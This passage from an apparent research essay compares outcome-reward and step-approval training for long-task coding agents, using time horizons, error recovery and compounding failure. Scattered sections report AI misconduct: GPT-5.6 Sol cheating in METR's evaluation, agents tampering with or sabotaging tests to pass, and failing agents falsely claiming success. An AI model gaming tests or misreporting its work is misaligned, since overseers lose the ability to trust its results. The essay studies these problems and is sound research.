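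METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected a modelling error, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

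These numbers are less precise than they look. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says the test suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the true time horizon could often be half or double the estimate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models now solve most of its tasks.

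An agent that succeeds half the time is not reliable, and the horizon at 80% success is much shorter. A logistic curve of the kind METR fits has the form

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for $p=0.8$ gives $h_{80}=h_{50}\cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$. If $\beta=1$, an agent with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes has an 80% horizon of 80 minutes. If $\beta=0.6$, it has one of about 32 minutes. Two agents can therefore share a 50% horizon and differ greatly in the length of work that a user could safely give them. Approval training might leave one horizon almost unchanged and shorten the other, so a comparison has to report both.

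### Why the trend is not all due to outcome reward

The horizon was already growing before developers began large-scale reinforcement learning on outcomes. METR's series starts with GPT-2 in 2019. If the horizon had doubled every 196 days from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, a model released at the time of Claude Opus 4.5 would have had a horizon of just under two hours. The measured value was more than five hours, or at least four after the correction. By this rough calculation, faster growth made the horizon two or three times as long. Outcome reward may have contributed more than that, since gains from other sources may have slowed at the same time, so the estimate depends heavily on a guess about how the horizon would have grown without it.

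Larger and better base models explain some of the growth. DeepSeek found that outcome training also works better on such models, so the two effects multiply and their contributions can't simply be separated.

The software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, also matters. It determines which tools the agent has, what it remembers and what happens after an error. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers, concludes that the harness, rather than the model, often limits the length of task an agent can complete. It lists measuring how much each contributes as one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems. A coding agent given a better way to summarise its progress may handle longer tasks with no new training.

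Longer supervised examples can raise reliability too. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to imitate a stronger model's work in a computer terminal, without reinforcement learning. They changed only how much of each example they kept, then ran every test task eight times. Keeping 12,000 tokens instead of 4,000 raised the number of successful attempts from 78 to 111, and the number of tasks solved at least six times out of eight from 4 to 9. With 16,000 tokens, the agent did no better overall. Training first on short examples and then adding only the most suitable long ones raised successes to 126.

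In the experiment, which measured reliability directly, the number of consistently solved tasks doubled, though from a low base. An agent trained on approval could also start from long examples, so it could keep this part of the progress since 2024.

Learning from a stronger model can match outcome training. In the comparison by Golubev and colleagues, this method raised Skywork-SWE from 6.4% to 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-agent-LM from 14.3% to 40.2%. DeepSeek found something similar in mathematics. Its 32-billion-parameter model trained by outcome reward scored 47.0% on the AIME, while one trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.6%.

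This does not make outcome reward unnecessary, because DeepSeek-R1 learned its own skill through it. A developer who trains an agent only on approval, but starts it from examples written by a model like this, still gets some of the gain from outcome training. The agent may also pick up bad habits that the teacher model learned from outcome training. How much of each carries over is uncertain, and a study using this setup would need to report how the teacher acquired its skill.

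### What the leading laboratories do

DeepSeek and the developers of several open coding agents have published their training methods. Outsiders know much less about how companies trained the best commercial models. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the details of how OpenAI built o1, Anthropic built Claude 3.7 and Google built Gemini 2.5 are unknown.

Anthropic trains models in coding environments where passing a check earns reward, according to its November 2025 report on reward hacking. OpenAI trained process reward models for mathematics in 2023. The large laboratories probably use outcome reward heavily, since open developers got large gains from it and it is simple to run wherever a program can check the result. It is unclear whether the laboratories also reward single steps, either with rewards that a model learned from outcomes or with a reviewer's judgement of each step.

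If a commercial model already learns partly from step rewards, removing the outcome reward would remove only part of the training that produced its time horizon. But MONA's rule would also exclude step rewards derived from outcomes. An outsider therefore cannot assume that switching to approval training would lose all the growth in METR's horizons, or work out which part it would keep.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

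Some of the gain may also not be real, because an agent can pass a test without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard harness. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's private reasoning, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

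METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheats. Under that rule, R&D World reports, Sol's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the horizon above 270 hours, and excluding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

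The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. That gap equals about 13 months of progress at the recent pace of one doubling every 89 days, and it depends entirely on a scoring rule. The 270-hour figure is also extrapolated from the fitted curve, since it is far beyond the longest task in the suite.

Discarding the attempts in which a model cheated introduces a new bias. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that doing so meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks. If a model cheats mostly on hard tasks, the remaining attempts are mostly at tasks it could do honestly.

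METR's normal rule fits the meaning of reliability used here. Even so, 11.3 hours may understate what Sol could do, because a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly if cheating had been impossible. A comparison with approval training would have the same limitation. If outcome reward teaches an agent to take shortcuts, counting them as failures measures how the agent behaves, but not how capable a better-designed outcome reward could make it.

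METR's evaluation doesn't show that outcome reward caused the cheating, though it is a plausible cause. People who train coding agents expect the agents to try to cheat. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks, recommends filtering the agent's commands because the agent may otherwise "win" by sabotaging the test setup, much as the billing agent did when it let the program overwrite the list of correct totals.

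### What a fair comparison would need

Suppose an outcome-trained agent passes the tests in 60 of 100 attempts, but tampers with the tests in 15 of those. An approval-trained agent passes in 50 of 100 attempts and tampers in 2 of those. The approval-trained agent scores 10 points lower on the training reward, but it succeeds honestly 48 times, compared with 45 for the outcome-trained agent. A study that measured performance by the training reward would report that approval made the agent worse, even though honest completions rose slightly.

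The score should therefore come from tests the agent cannot see or change, on tasks used neither in training nor in choosing settings. Hidden tests can still be weak. Chen and colleagues cite research which found that a substantial share of reported SWE-bench solutions passed because the tests were poor or because the model had seen related data in training. People would need to read a sample of the passing attempts, and the study should report its results with cheating counted in more than one way, as METR did for Sol.

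Evaluations can just as easily err in the other direction, by favoring approval-trained agents. Chen and colleagues warn that the step-level signals researchers use to train agents and to evaluate them may share assumptions about what progress looks like. If one overseer's scores train an agent and a similar overseer then compares it with an outcome-trained agent, the approval-trained agent will look better than it is. It could win by writing tidy, plausible changes that don't fix the bug.

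Pass-or-fail reward can also distort behaviour without any cheating. Golubev and colleagues observe that it encourages an agent to submit a change "at any cost", even when the change is unlikely to be right. An approval-trained agent might stop and admit that it is stuck. Both attempts count as failures on SWE-bench, but a company that runs the billing program would much prefer the agent that admits it is stuck. A comparison of reliability should therefore count confident wrong answers separately from admitted failures.

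Repeated attempts matter because one success reveals little about how often an agent will succeed. If an agent has a 20% chance of solving a task, it has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight tries:

$$1-(1-0.2)^8\approx 0.83.$$

An agent with a 20% chance of success on each try has about a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least six times out of eight. An agent with a 90% chance on each try has about a 96% chance. Dang and colleagues count tasks by both this test and a looser one, so they could distinguish an agent that solves new tasks from one that solves the same tasks more consistently.

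Repeated runs also make small losses easier to detect. Golubev and colleagues ran their final agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified and reported a standard error of 0.5 points. This implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 points for a single run, and about 2.2 points for the difference between single runs of two such agents. A study that ran each agent once could easily miss a two-point loss from approval training. With ten runs each, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.7 points, and the study would probably detect the loss.

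## Does outcome reward improve single steps or recovery from errors?

An agent can complete more tasks because it makes fewer mistakes or because it repairs more of them. In the billing repair, outcome training might make the agent less likely to make the wrong edit at step 212, or more likely to notice and undo it at step 260. An overseer who scores steps one at a time could probably teach the agent to avoid the edit, but it is less clear that the scores would teach it to recover. The reliability lost by switching to approval therefore depends partly on which skill outcome training improves.

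Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that this training mostly improved small models' recovery from errors. Studies of other models only partly support this finding.

### Comparing two models in the same situation

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about 4 billion parameters, mainly using GRPO with 16 attempts per task. This algorithm compares each attempt's final reward with the average for its group, much as Golubev and colleagues did.

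Success rates on whole tasks can't separate better steps from better recovery, because two models soon end up in different situations. The researchers therefore collected states from the middle of attempts, half from the model before training and half from the model after training. They put both models in each state with the same history, sampled 16 next actions from each model, and averaged the scores of those actions.

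Answering this question requires a trustworthy score for a single action, which few tasks offer. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal, and a program can calculate the exact value of every move, assuming the best possible play afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent writes a program and can revise it after seeing the unit test results, for up to ten turns. Each step's score is the share of tests the program passes.

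The FrozenLake score is close to what a perfect overseer would give under MONA, because it is based on how a move changes the agent's chance of success. The DeepCoder-MT score, however, covers only the current program, so a rough draft that reveals why a test fails would score badly even if it led to a correct program on the next turn.

### Slightly worse steps, better repairs

The trained model completed more tasks than the starting model, but it did not take better steps in ordinary states. It did better in only 42.8% of FrozenLake states and 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT states, and its average score was no higher.

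The researchers then created error states. In FrozenLake, they made a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they used a smaller model to change the program so that it passed fewer tests. From these states, the trained model usually chose the better action and finished the task more often.

| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
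| Error states where the trained model acted better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success from error states, starting model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success from error states, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

Zhu and colleagues call these error states proxies, since an injected mistake may differ from one an agent makes itself. They also ran a smaller test with real mistakes on BFCL, a benchmark in which an agent carries out requests by calling software functions. They took 191 partial attempts containing a failed call, about half from each model, and had each model take the next action. The trained model corrected the call in 41.4% of cases and the starting model in 27.2%.

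The step scores fell gradually during training. On DeepCoder-MT, the reward for the whole task rose by 0.331 while the average step score fell by 0.097. The step scores were measured on a fixed set of 512 states from the starting model's attempts, so the fall did not happen because the trained model was reaching harder states. The trained model was also slightly worse early in a task and better later. This may be the same effect, since an agent deep into a task has often already made a mistake.

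Zhu and colleagues suggest that training taught the model to combine familiar actions into long attempts more reliably. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the starting model gave the trained model's actions nearly as much probability as its own. But whole successful attempts by the trained model were far more probable under the trained model than under the starting one. This second result shows that training changed the model a lot, but not that it improved recovery from errors. On average, any model gives its own output more probability than a different model does, and the difference adds up over a long attempt.

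### What happens when turns run out

An agent that succeeds by repairing mistakes needs spare turns. When Zhu and colleagues cut the number of turns, the trained model's advantage shrank and sometimes reversed. With all ten turns on DeepCoder-MT, the trained Qwen3-4B solved 59.0% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 48.3% for the starting model. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model solved 29.2% and the starting model solved 34.0%. The tasks were still solvable with fewer turns, because an agent can submit a correct program on its first turn.

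Checking whether a model solves a task at least once in eight attempts helps to show whether training widened the range of tasks it can solve, though it does not measure reliability. With enough turns, the trained model kept its lead even when the researchers allowed 128 attempts, so training had done more than make its existing successes more frequent. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, reported the same for agents that use tools, and found that supervised training on matched data had the opposite effect. They attribute the wider range to the agent's own exploration. Approval training also uses the agent's own attempts, so it could keep some of this benefit.

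The fixed turn limit may explain why step quality fell. The agent gets the same reward for passing the tests on turn 2 as on turn 10, so it has no incentive to get its first program right. It may learn to submit a poor program early to see the test results.

Zhu and colleagues tried a remedy called BudgetMix, which keeps the outcome reward but draws a turn limit at random for each task, from ten values between 10% and 100% of the maximum. The model is told its limit and how many turns remain, and it gets no reward if it runs out of turns. The table compares the methods for Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO, again counting tasks solved at least once in eight attempts.

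| Task | Turns allowed | Starting model | Ordinary outcome training | BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 25% | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| FrozenLake | 100% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 25% | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 100% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| BFCL | 25% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| BFCL | 100% | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 25% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% |
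| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 100% | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

Across two model sizes and three training algorithms, BudgetMix beat ordinary outcome training by an average of 7.5 points when models were allowed a quarter of the turns, and by about one point when they were allowed all of them. Some of the gain may come from practice with short turn limits, which ordinary training never provides. But BudgetMix also stopped the fall in step quality, and on some states it made individual steps better than the starting model's.

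Outcome reward therefore doesn't have to make single steps worse. If a study compares approval only with ordinary outcome training, an improvement in single steps could seem to come from approval even though a random turn limit would also have produced it. A fair comparison should include an outcome-trained agent that had a reason to save turns.

### Adding signals for each step

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether finer feedback would help. In FrozenLake, rewarding each move by its exact value kept the trained model ahead when turns were short. GiGPO and PPO, which estimate the value of steps from final results, also helped. GiGPO compares attempts that passed through the same state and credits the next action according to how those attempts ended. PPO trains a second model to predict the eventual reward. With a quarter of the turns, the two methods raised Qwen3-4B to about 38%, compared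 with 28.7% under GRPO. The benefit was less consistent for the larger Qwen3-8B, where GiGPO reached 34.6%, compared with 34.0% for the starting model.

Nobody can calculate exact step values on BFCL, where GiGPO and PPO did little better than GRPO when turns were short. GiGPO needs many attempts to pass through the same state, which happens often on a small grid but rarely in programming.

Both methods take their signal from outcomes, so neither is step-level approval. The nearest equivalent was a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored each action from 0 to 10 before the environment ran it, given the task, the history and the number of turns left. Its scores did not help consistently, particularly on BFCL. Zhu and colleagues were not testing a one-step horizon, so this result is better evidence about how hard it is to judge steps than about MONA.

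### Do other agents show the same pattern?

The study used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters for most of its tests. Its longest tasks allowed 70 turns, far fewer than the 500 steps of the billing repair. Only two tasks had step scores, and one of them was a toy grid.

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026), another study of a small model, found a different result for recovery. It used GPT-5.6 Terra to mark every mistaken step in attempts by Qwen3-8B on BFCL and a customer-service benchmark, and to judge whether the agent later corrected it. Before training, about 84% of attempts contained a mistake, and the model corrected only 19% of its mistaken steps. Outcome training with Reinforce++, an algorithm similar to GRPO, reduced the number of mistakes but left the rate of recovery largely unchanged.

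Both results could be right, because Zhu and colleagues gave the two models the same mistakes, while Li and Cai counted the mistakes each model made itself. A model that stops making easy mistakes is left with harder ones, so its recovery rate can stay flat even as it gets better at repairing any given mistake. The outcome training in Li and Cai's comparison also raised the average benchmark score by less than two points, so there was little improvement to explain. Still, their measure is closer to what a user would notice, and by that measure recovery barely improved.

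Li and Cai got better results by training recovery directly. They returned the agent to a point after it had gone wrong, gave it a hint from a stronger model and let it continue. They then removed the hint and rewarded the new actions according to how much the final result improved. This raised the recovery rate by 2.5 points over Reinforce++ and the average score from 41.3 to 45.4.

Larger coding agents seem to improve in more ways. The strongest evidence comes from *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, in which Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the agent's work passed, and it fell to zero if the agent broke an existing feature. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20.0 points. It also used fewer steps. On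 DeepSWE, a benchmark unrelated to the agent of the same name, the median attempt fell from 150 steps to 98.

The starting model often came close to success, and its median failed attempt on DeepSWE still passed 86% of the target tests. When it failed, it forgot requirements, tested only the cases it had already handled, broke working features or relied on unchecked assumptions. The trained model avoided these failures in the pairs of attempts that Mehta and colleagues read. They chose those pairs from tasks that only the trained model had solved, which may make the improvement look more clear-cut than it is. They also ran each benchmark once, and their employer, Surge AI, sells training data. But the trained model needed a third fewer steps, which would not normally happen if it had only got better at repairing errors.

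*ExecCritic* (2026) reports a similar result for a 35-billion-parameter model. Training raised the success rate of the model's first submitted repair from 61.2% to 68.3% on SWE-bench Verified, and revising the repair after test feedback added another 4.3 points. Training improved the first submission by more than revision added, but an agent may make and correct many mistakes before it submits anything.

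Outcome training may improve whatever most often causes a model to fail. A small model makes frequent mistakes, so it gains from learning to repair them, while a strong model may gain more from learning to remember every requirement. No study has tested this by running Zhu and colleagues' matched-state comparison on a large model. Strong models also differ widely in how often they recover from errors. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under complex rules, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of its errors after detailed feedback, while OpenAI's older o3 corrected 18.57%.

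### Would approval teach an agent to repair its mistakes?

Suppose the billing agent has spent 47 steps building on its wrong edit. At step 259 it can either add another tidy change or undo the work. An overseer who rewards polish might score the tidy change 0.7 and undoing the work 0.4, since undoing it leaves the program as it was at step 211. Training on those scores would teach the agent to keep building on the wrong edit. An overseer who estimates the chance of finishing the repair might give the tidy change 0.2 and undoing the work 0.8, which would teach the agent to recover from its error.

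MONA requires the second kind of score, so approval can keep the gains that Zhu and colleagues found. But the overseer has to recognise that the earlier edit was wrong, and mistaken repairs can look convincing. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, failed recoveries often consisted of repeated repairs that were each plausible but addressed the wrong cause. An overseer reviewing these repairs one at a time could approve them all. Agents that could not recover also commonly falsely claimed success, and 84% of this fabrication began at or after the point where failure had become locked in.

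*When to Intervene?* (2026) covers 727 attempts that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Easier tasks may also have errors that are easier to repair, so this does not prove that full recovery caused the success. But it suggests that rewarding each repair is not enough, and that an overseer should also keep track of mistakes that are still unrepaired.

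To learn recovery, an agent also has to make mistakes during training and sometimes try a good repair. Mistakes are common, but good repairs may be much rarer. *PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 failures by Qwen3-8B on simulated household tasks, where a program could identify the first action that moved the agent away from its goal. When the model replayed the task from that mistake without help, it succeeded 8% of the time. Correcting the mistake raised the success rate to 59%. Leaving the mistake in place but dictating the next two actions raised it to 58%, so repairing the mistake helped about as much as preventing it.

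He and colleagues also derived how strongly training pushes a model towards a recovery action $a^*$ when it learns only from actions that it samples itself:

$$g(a^*)=p(a^*)\big(w(a^*)-\mathbb{E}_p[w]\big).$$

Here $p(a^*)$ is the probability that the model takes the recovery action, $w(a^*)$ is that action's score, and $\mathbb{E}_p[w]$ is the average score of the actions the model takes. The formula holds for any action score, so it covers both approval and outcome reward. If the repair scores 0.9 and the average is 0.3, the push is 0.18 when the model tries the repair 30% of the time, but 0.006 when the model tries it 1% of the time. Even a perfect overseer therefore can't teach the model much about a repair it almost never tries.

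One advantage of approval here is that the overseer can reward a good repair as soon as the agent tries it, even if the agent later fails for another reason. Outcome reward usually reinforces a repair only if the attempt succeeds, and under GRPO the agent learns nothing from a task if every attempt at it fails.

The overseer could also suggest a repair instead of waiting for one. In the PivotOPD method, a larger model finds the mistake, names a better action, and then names the next one or two recovery actions. The trained model recovered about nine times as often as the starting model, and 26.9 points more often than a version that learned only to avoid mistakes. PivotOPD differs from step-level approval because the larger model reads the outcome before looking for the mistake, and training keeps an outcome reward. But the larger model names each recovery action from the history up to that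 point, so an overseer who never sees the outcome could also suggest recovery actions.

Supervised examples can also teach recovery. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model to imitate 8,577 verified recoveries by agents that operate a computer. The model's success rate over three attempts rose from 9.2% to 24.5%, even when it started tasks from the beginning and had no earlier error to repair. Training on successful attempts from the same workflows helped much less. A developer could train an agent on these examples before training it on approval, but someone would still have to use outcomes to verify that the recoveries worked.

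Examples used to teach recovery probably need to contain realistic mistakes. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), supervised training on artificial errors taught models to correct those errors but not their own. The same problem could affect approval training that deliberately places agents in damaged states. *ReTerm* (2026) avoids this by building recovery tasks from the agent's own errors and mixing them with ordinary tasks. During outcome training, reward rose on both kinds of task, but more on the recovery tasks.

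Approval training could use the same mixture, with an overseer's score for each attempted repair replacing the final reward. The overseer could look for the three stages of recovery described in *RIPPLE* (2026): deciding when to stop, working out what went wrong and changing what the agent does next. *RIPPLE* argues that existing step-level methods don't train these stages separately. In the billing repair, an overseer might reward the agent for rerunning an earlier check at step 255, tracing the failure to the edit at step 212, and undoing that edit at step 260. Researchers could test whether this preserves the gains from outcome training by comparing how often agents trained each way finish a task when started from the same real mistakes.

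## How does a small loss per step grow over a long task?

Approval training could make an agent slightly more likely to make a mistake, or slightly worse at correcting one. Either change would be hard to see in a single step, but over hundreds of steps it could determine whether the task succeeds. The simplest way to estimate the effect is to assume that every step has the same small chance of ruining the task. This gives useful rules of thumb, but real agents' success often falls with task length differently than this assumption predicts, so forecasts from short tests can be much too high or too low.

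### The same risk at every step

Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the agent makes an error at a given step that ruins the task. Suppose for now that the agent never repairs such errors, and that the risk at one step does not depend on what happened at the others. The agent then completes a task of $T$ steps with probability

$$S(T)=(1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

The billing repair has 500 steps. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the agent succeeds in $0.999^{500}$ of attempts, or about 61%. With an error rate of 0.2%, it succeeds in about 37%. An increase of 0.1 percentage points in the error rate per step therefore makes the agent fail about 24 more repairs in every hundred.

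To find the longest task that the agent completes with probability $p$, solve the formula for $T$:

$$T_p=\frac{\ln p}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}\approx\frac{\ln(1/p)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Since $\varepsilon$ is in the denominator, doubling the error rate halves the length at every success level.

| Error rate per step | Success over 50 steps | Success over 500 steps | Length at 80% success | Length at 50% success |
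|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 61% | about 223 steps | about 693 steps |
| 0.2% | 90% | 37% | about 111 steps | about 346 steps |

Doubling the per-step error rate also roughly squares the success rate, because it has about the same effect as doubling the length of the task. A 95% success rate falls to about 90%, and a 50% success rate falls to about 25%. The loss in percentage points is largest on tasks that the better agent completes about half the time.

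Detecting a change this small by judging steps takes a lot of data. By a standard calculation (5% significance level, 80% chance of detecting the difference), researchers would need about 23,500 correctly judged steps from each agent to tell 0.1% from 0.2%. About 65 complete attempts at the 500-step repair from each agent would also be enough. Those attempts contain more steps in total, but a test at the end can check each attempt.

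### Errors that the agent repairs

Agents do repair some of their errors. If the agent repairs a fraction $\rho$ of them, the rate that matters is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{eff}}=\varepsilon(1-\rho).$$

An agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%. If approval training lowered the repaired share to 80%, the effective rate would double to 0.2%, and success on the billing repair would fall from 61% to 37%. Making twice as many errors while still repairing 90% of them would have the same effect.

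The same loss has less effect on an agent that rarely recovers. If the repaired share falls from 20% to 10%, the effective rate rises only from 0.8% to 0.9%. Damage to recovery would therefore harm the best agents proportionally more, and developers would most want to use those agents on long tasks.

The formula ignores how long a repair takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. Suppose a contaminated run has a 1.8% chance of repair and a 0.2% chance of failing for good at each step. The agent still repairs 90% of its errors given enough time, but each error lasts about 50 steps on average, much like the wrong edit in the billing repair. With 1% raw errors, the agent finishes 500 steps with a clean program only about 48% of the time, because about a quarter of attempts end with an error still unrepaired.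 An overseer could raise reliability by rewarding prompt checks of each edit, even if the agent repaired the same share of its errors.

There are few good estimates of $\rho$ for long tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classifies mistakes made in software engineering and computer use. In one set of runs, the agent never recovered from its mistake in 69.5% of cases and never noticed it in 38.5%. The classification covers failed attempts, so these figures probably make recovery look rarer than it is.

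Wang and colleagues also studied only failures, 95 of them, mostly from teams of agents answering research questions. The error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run, and the agents never corrected it. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, so an overseer reading it could have marked down the steps that ignored the evidence. But the language model that annotated the runs already knew they had failed, which makes an early mistake easier to spot.

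### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons, which measure a task in human time instead of agent steps. If the agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time, its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}.$$

Here $h$ is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. METR (2026) stresses that these hours do not measure how long the agent can work independently.

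A constant failure rate also determines how much the horizon shrinks when users demand more reliability. The 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise. He took the fit as a hint that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes, but he had not formally compared it with the fit of other curves.

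Under this model, if approval training doubled the failure rate per human minute, the agent's half-life would halve. That would set a developer back one doubling of the time horizon, which is about three months of progress at the pace METR has measured since 2024, or six and a half months at the pace since 2019.

### Why the half-life is probably not constant

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve from survival analysis, the Weibull distribution:

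$$S(t)=e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}.$$

The scale $\lambda$ sets how long an agent typically lasts before failing, and the shape $k$ sets how its risk of failure changes during the task. If $k=1$, the risk per minute is constant, as Ord's model assumes, and if $k<1$, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every AI model, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant half-life, and estimated that their $k$ is typically about 0.6.

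With $k=0.6$, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 of the 50% horizon. The ratio is lower in METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Some of this gap may come from METR's method. Its estimates of human time are noisy, which tends to lower the 80% horizon, and a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve. Fitting other reasonable curves raises recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%.

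The lower $k$ makes the loss from approval training look larger when it is measured in task length. If approval doubled the risk at every point in the task, the horizon would fall to $2^{-1/0.6}$, or 31%, of its former value instead of 50%. That drop equals five months of progress at the faster pace or eleven at the slower one. The success rate on a task of fixed length would still be squared, whatever the value of $k$.

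The falling risk has two possible explanations, which would affect approval training differently. Agents may become less likely to fail once they have understood a task, in which case an overseer's errors would do the most damage early on. Alternatively, METR's tasks may differ in difficulty. Ord had already pointed out in 2025 that a mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even if the risk within each task is constant. If half the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and half have one of eight hours, average success is 58% on one-hour tasks and 45% on two-hour tasks. A single constant risk that gave 58% at one hour would give 34% at two hours.

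METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations, since longer tasks also tend to be harder. The data don't determine the shape of the curve either. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit about equally well, yet Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. An estimate of how much approval would shorten the 99% horizon would therefore depend mostly on which curve the researcher picked.

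### Measurements across task lengths

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, running each task three times. The paper grouped the tasks by how long they take a human, from under five minutes to more than two hours. Average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones.

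Researchers concluded from two worked examples that reliability decays faster than the formula $(1-\varepsilon)^T$ predicts. They assumed that long tasks take four times as many steps as short ones. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks, so it should have solved $0.758^4$, or 33%, of long ones, but it solved only 22.2%. Mistral Nemo also solved fewer medium tasks than predicted.

But the same calculation for all ten models predicts an average of 46% on long tasks, lower than the 50.5% they achieved. On these tasks, performance decayed more slowly than predicted for eight of the models and faster for the other two.

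Ord's original model, which assumes a constant risk of failure per human minute, does much worse on these data. A very long task takes a person at least 24 times as long as a short one. DeepSeek V3 solved 92.9% of short tasks, so under that assumption it would solve at most 17% of very long tasks, but it solved 79.8%.

The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps it takes a model. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks taking a person 45 to 60 minutes might need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of similar length needed 15 to 25. From the shortest group of tasks to the longest, the average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. They stopped attempts after 70 steps or 120,000 tokens of input, so some failures on long tasks may reflect these limits. The software results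 matter most for approval training, and the contrast with document processing suggests that the harm from a small loss per step could vary widely between kinds of work.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) used artificial tasks with a known number of steps, such as tracking account balances or applying a series of edits to a string. Mittal tested nine models, most of them older or small, over 10,664 attempts. The formula with a constant risk of error fitted better than a threshold or a straight line in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long attempts to 0.44 in the last third, which Mittal interprets as a rising risk of error.

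A constant risk of error at each step could produce the same fall in accuracy. If the agent gets one balance wrong at step 10, every later balance calculated from it is wrong too, even if the agent makes no further mistakes. Accuracy then drops over the attempt because old errors persist. To show that the risk rises, a study would have to count only new errors.

Mittal also estimates success of 42% over eight steps from an average step reliability of 0.61, but $0.61^8$ is about 2%. Averaging separate curves for easy and hard tasks could give 42%, and this would be another case where mixed difficulty makes decay look slower than it is on any one task. Mittal's more useful result for approval training is that success fell at about the same rate whether the model received the operations one per turn or all in one prompt. Packing several operations into each approved step therefore wouldn't by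 itself avoid compounding.

### When errors come together

The basic formula assumes that errors are independent, but agents' errors usually aren't. Wang and colleagues cite a measurement from SWE-agent, an early coding agent. An attempted edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time once the agent had failed at it. The failure may have confused the agent, or the edit may just have been hard.

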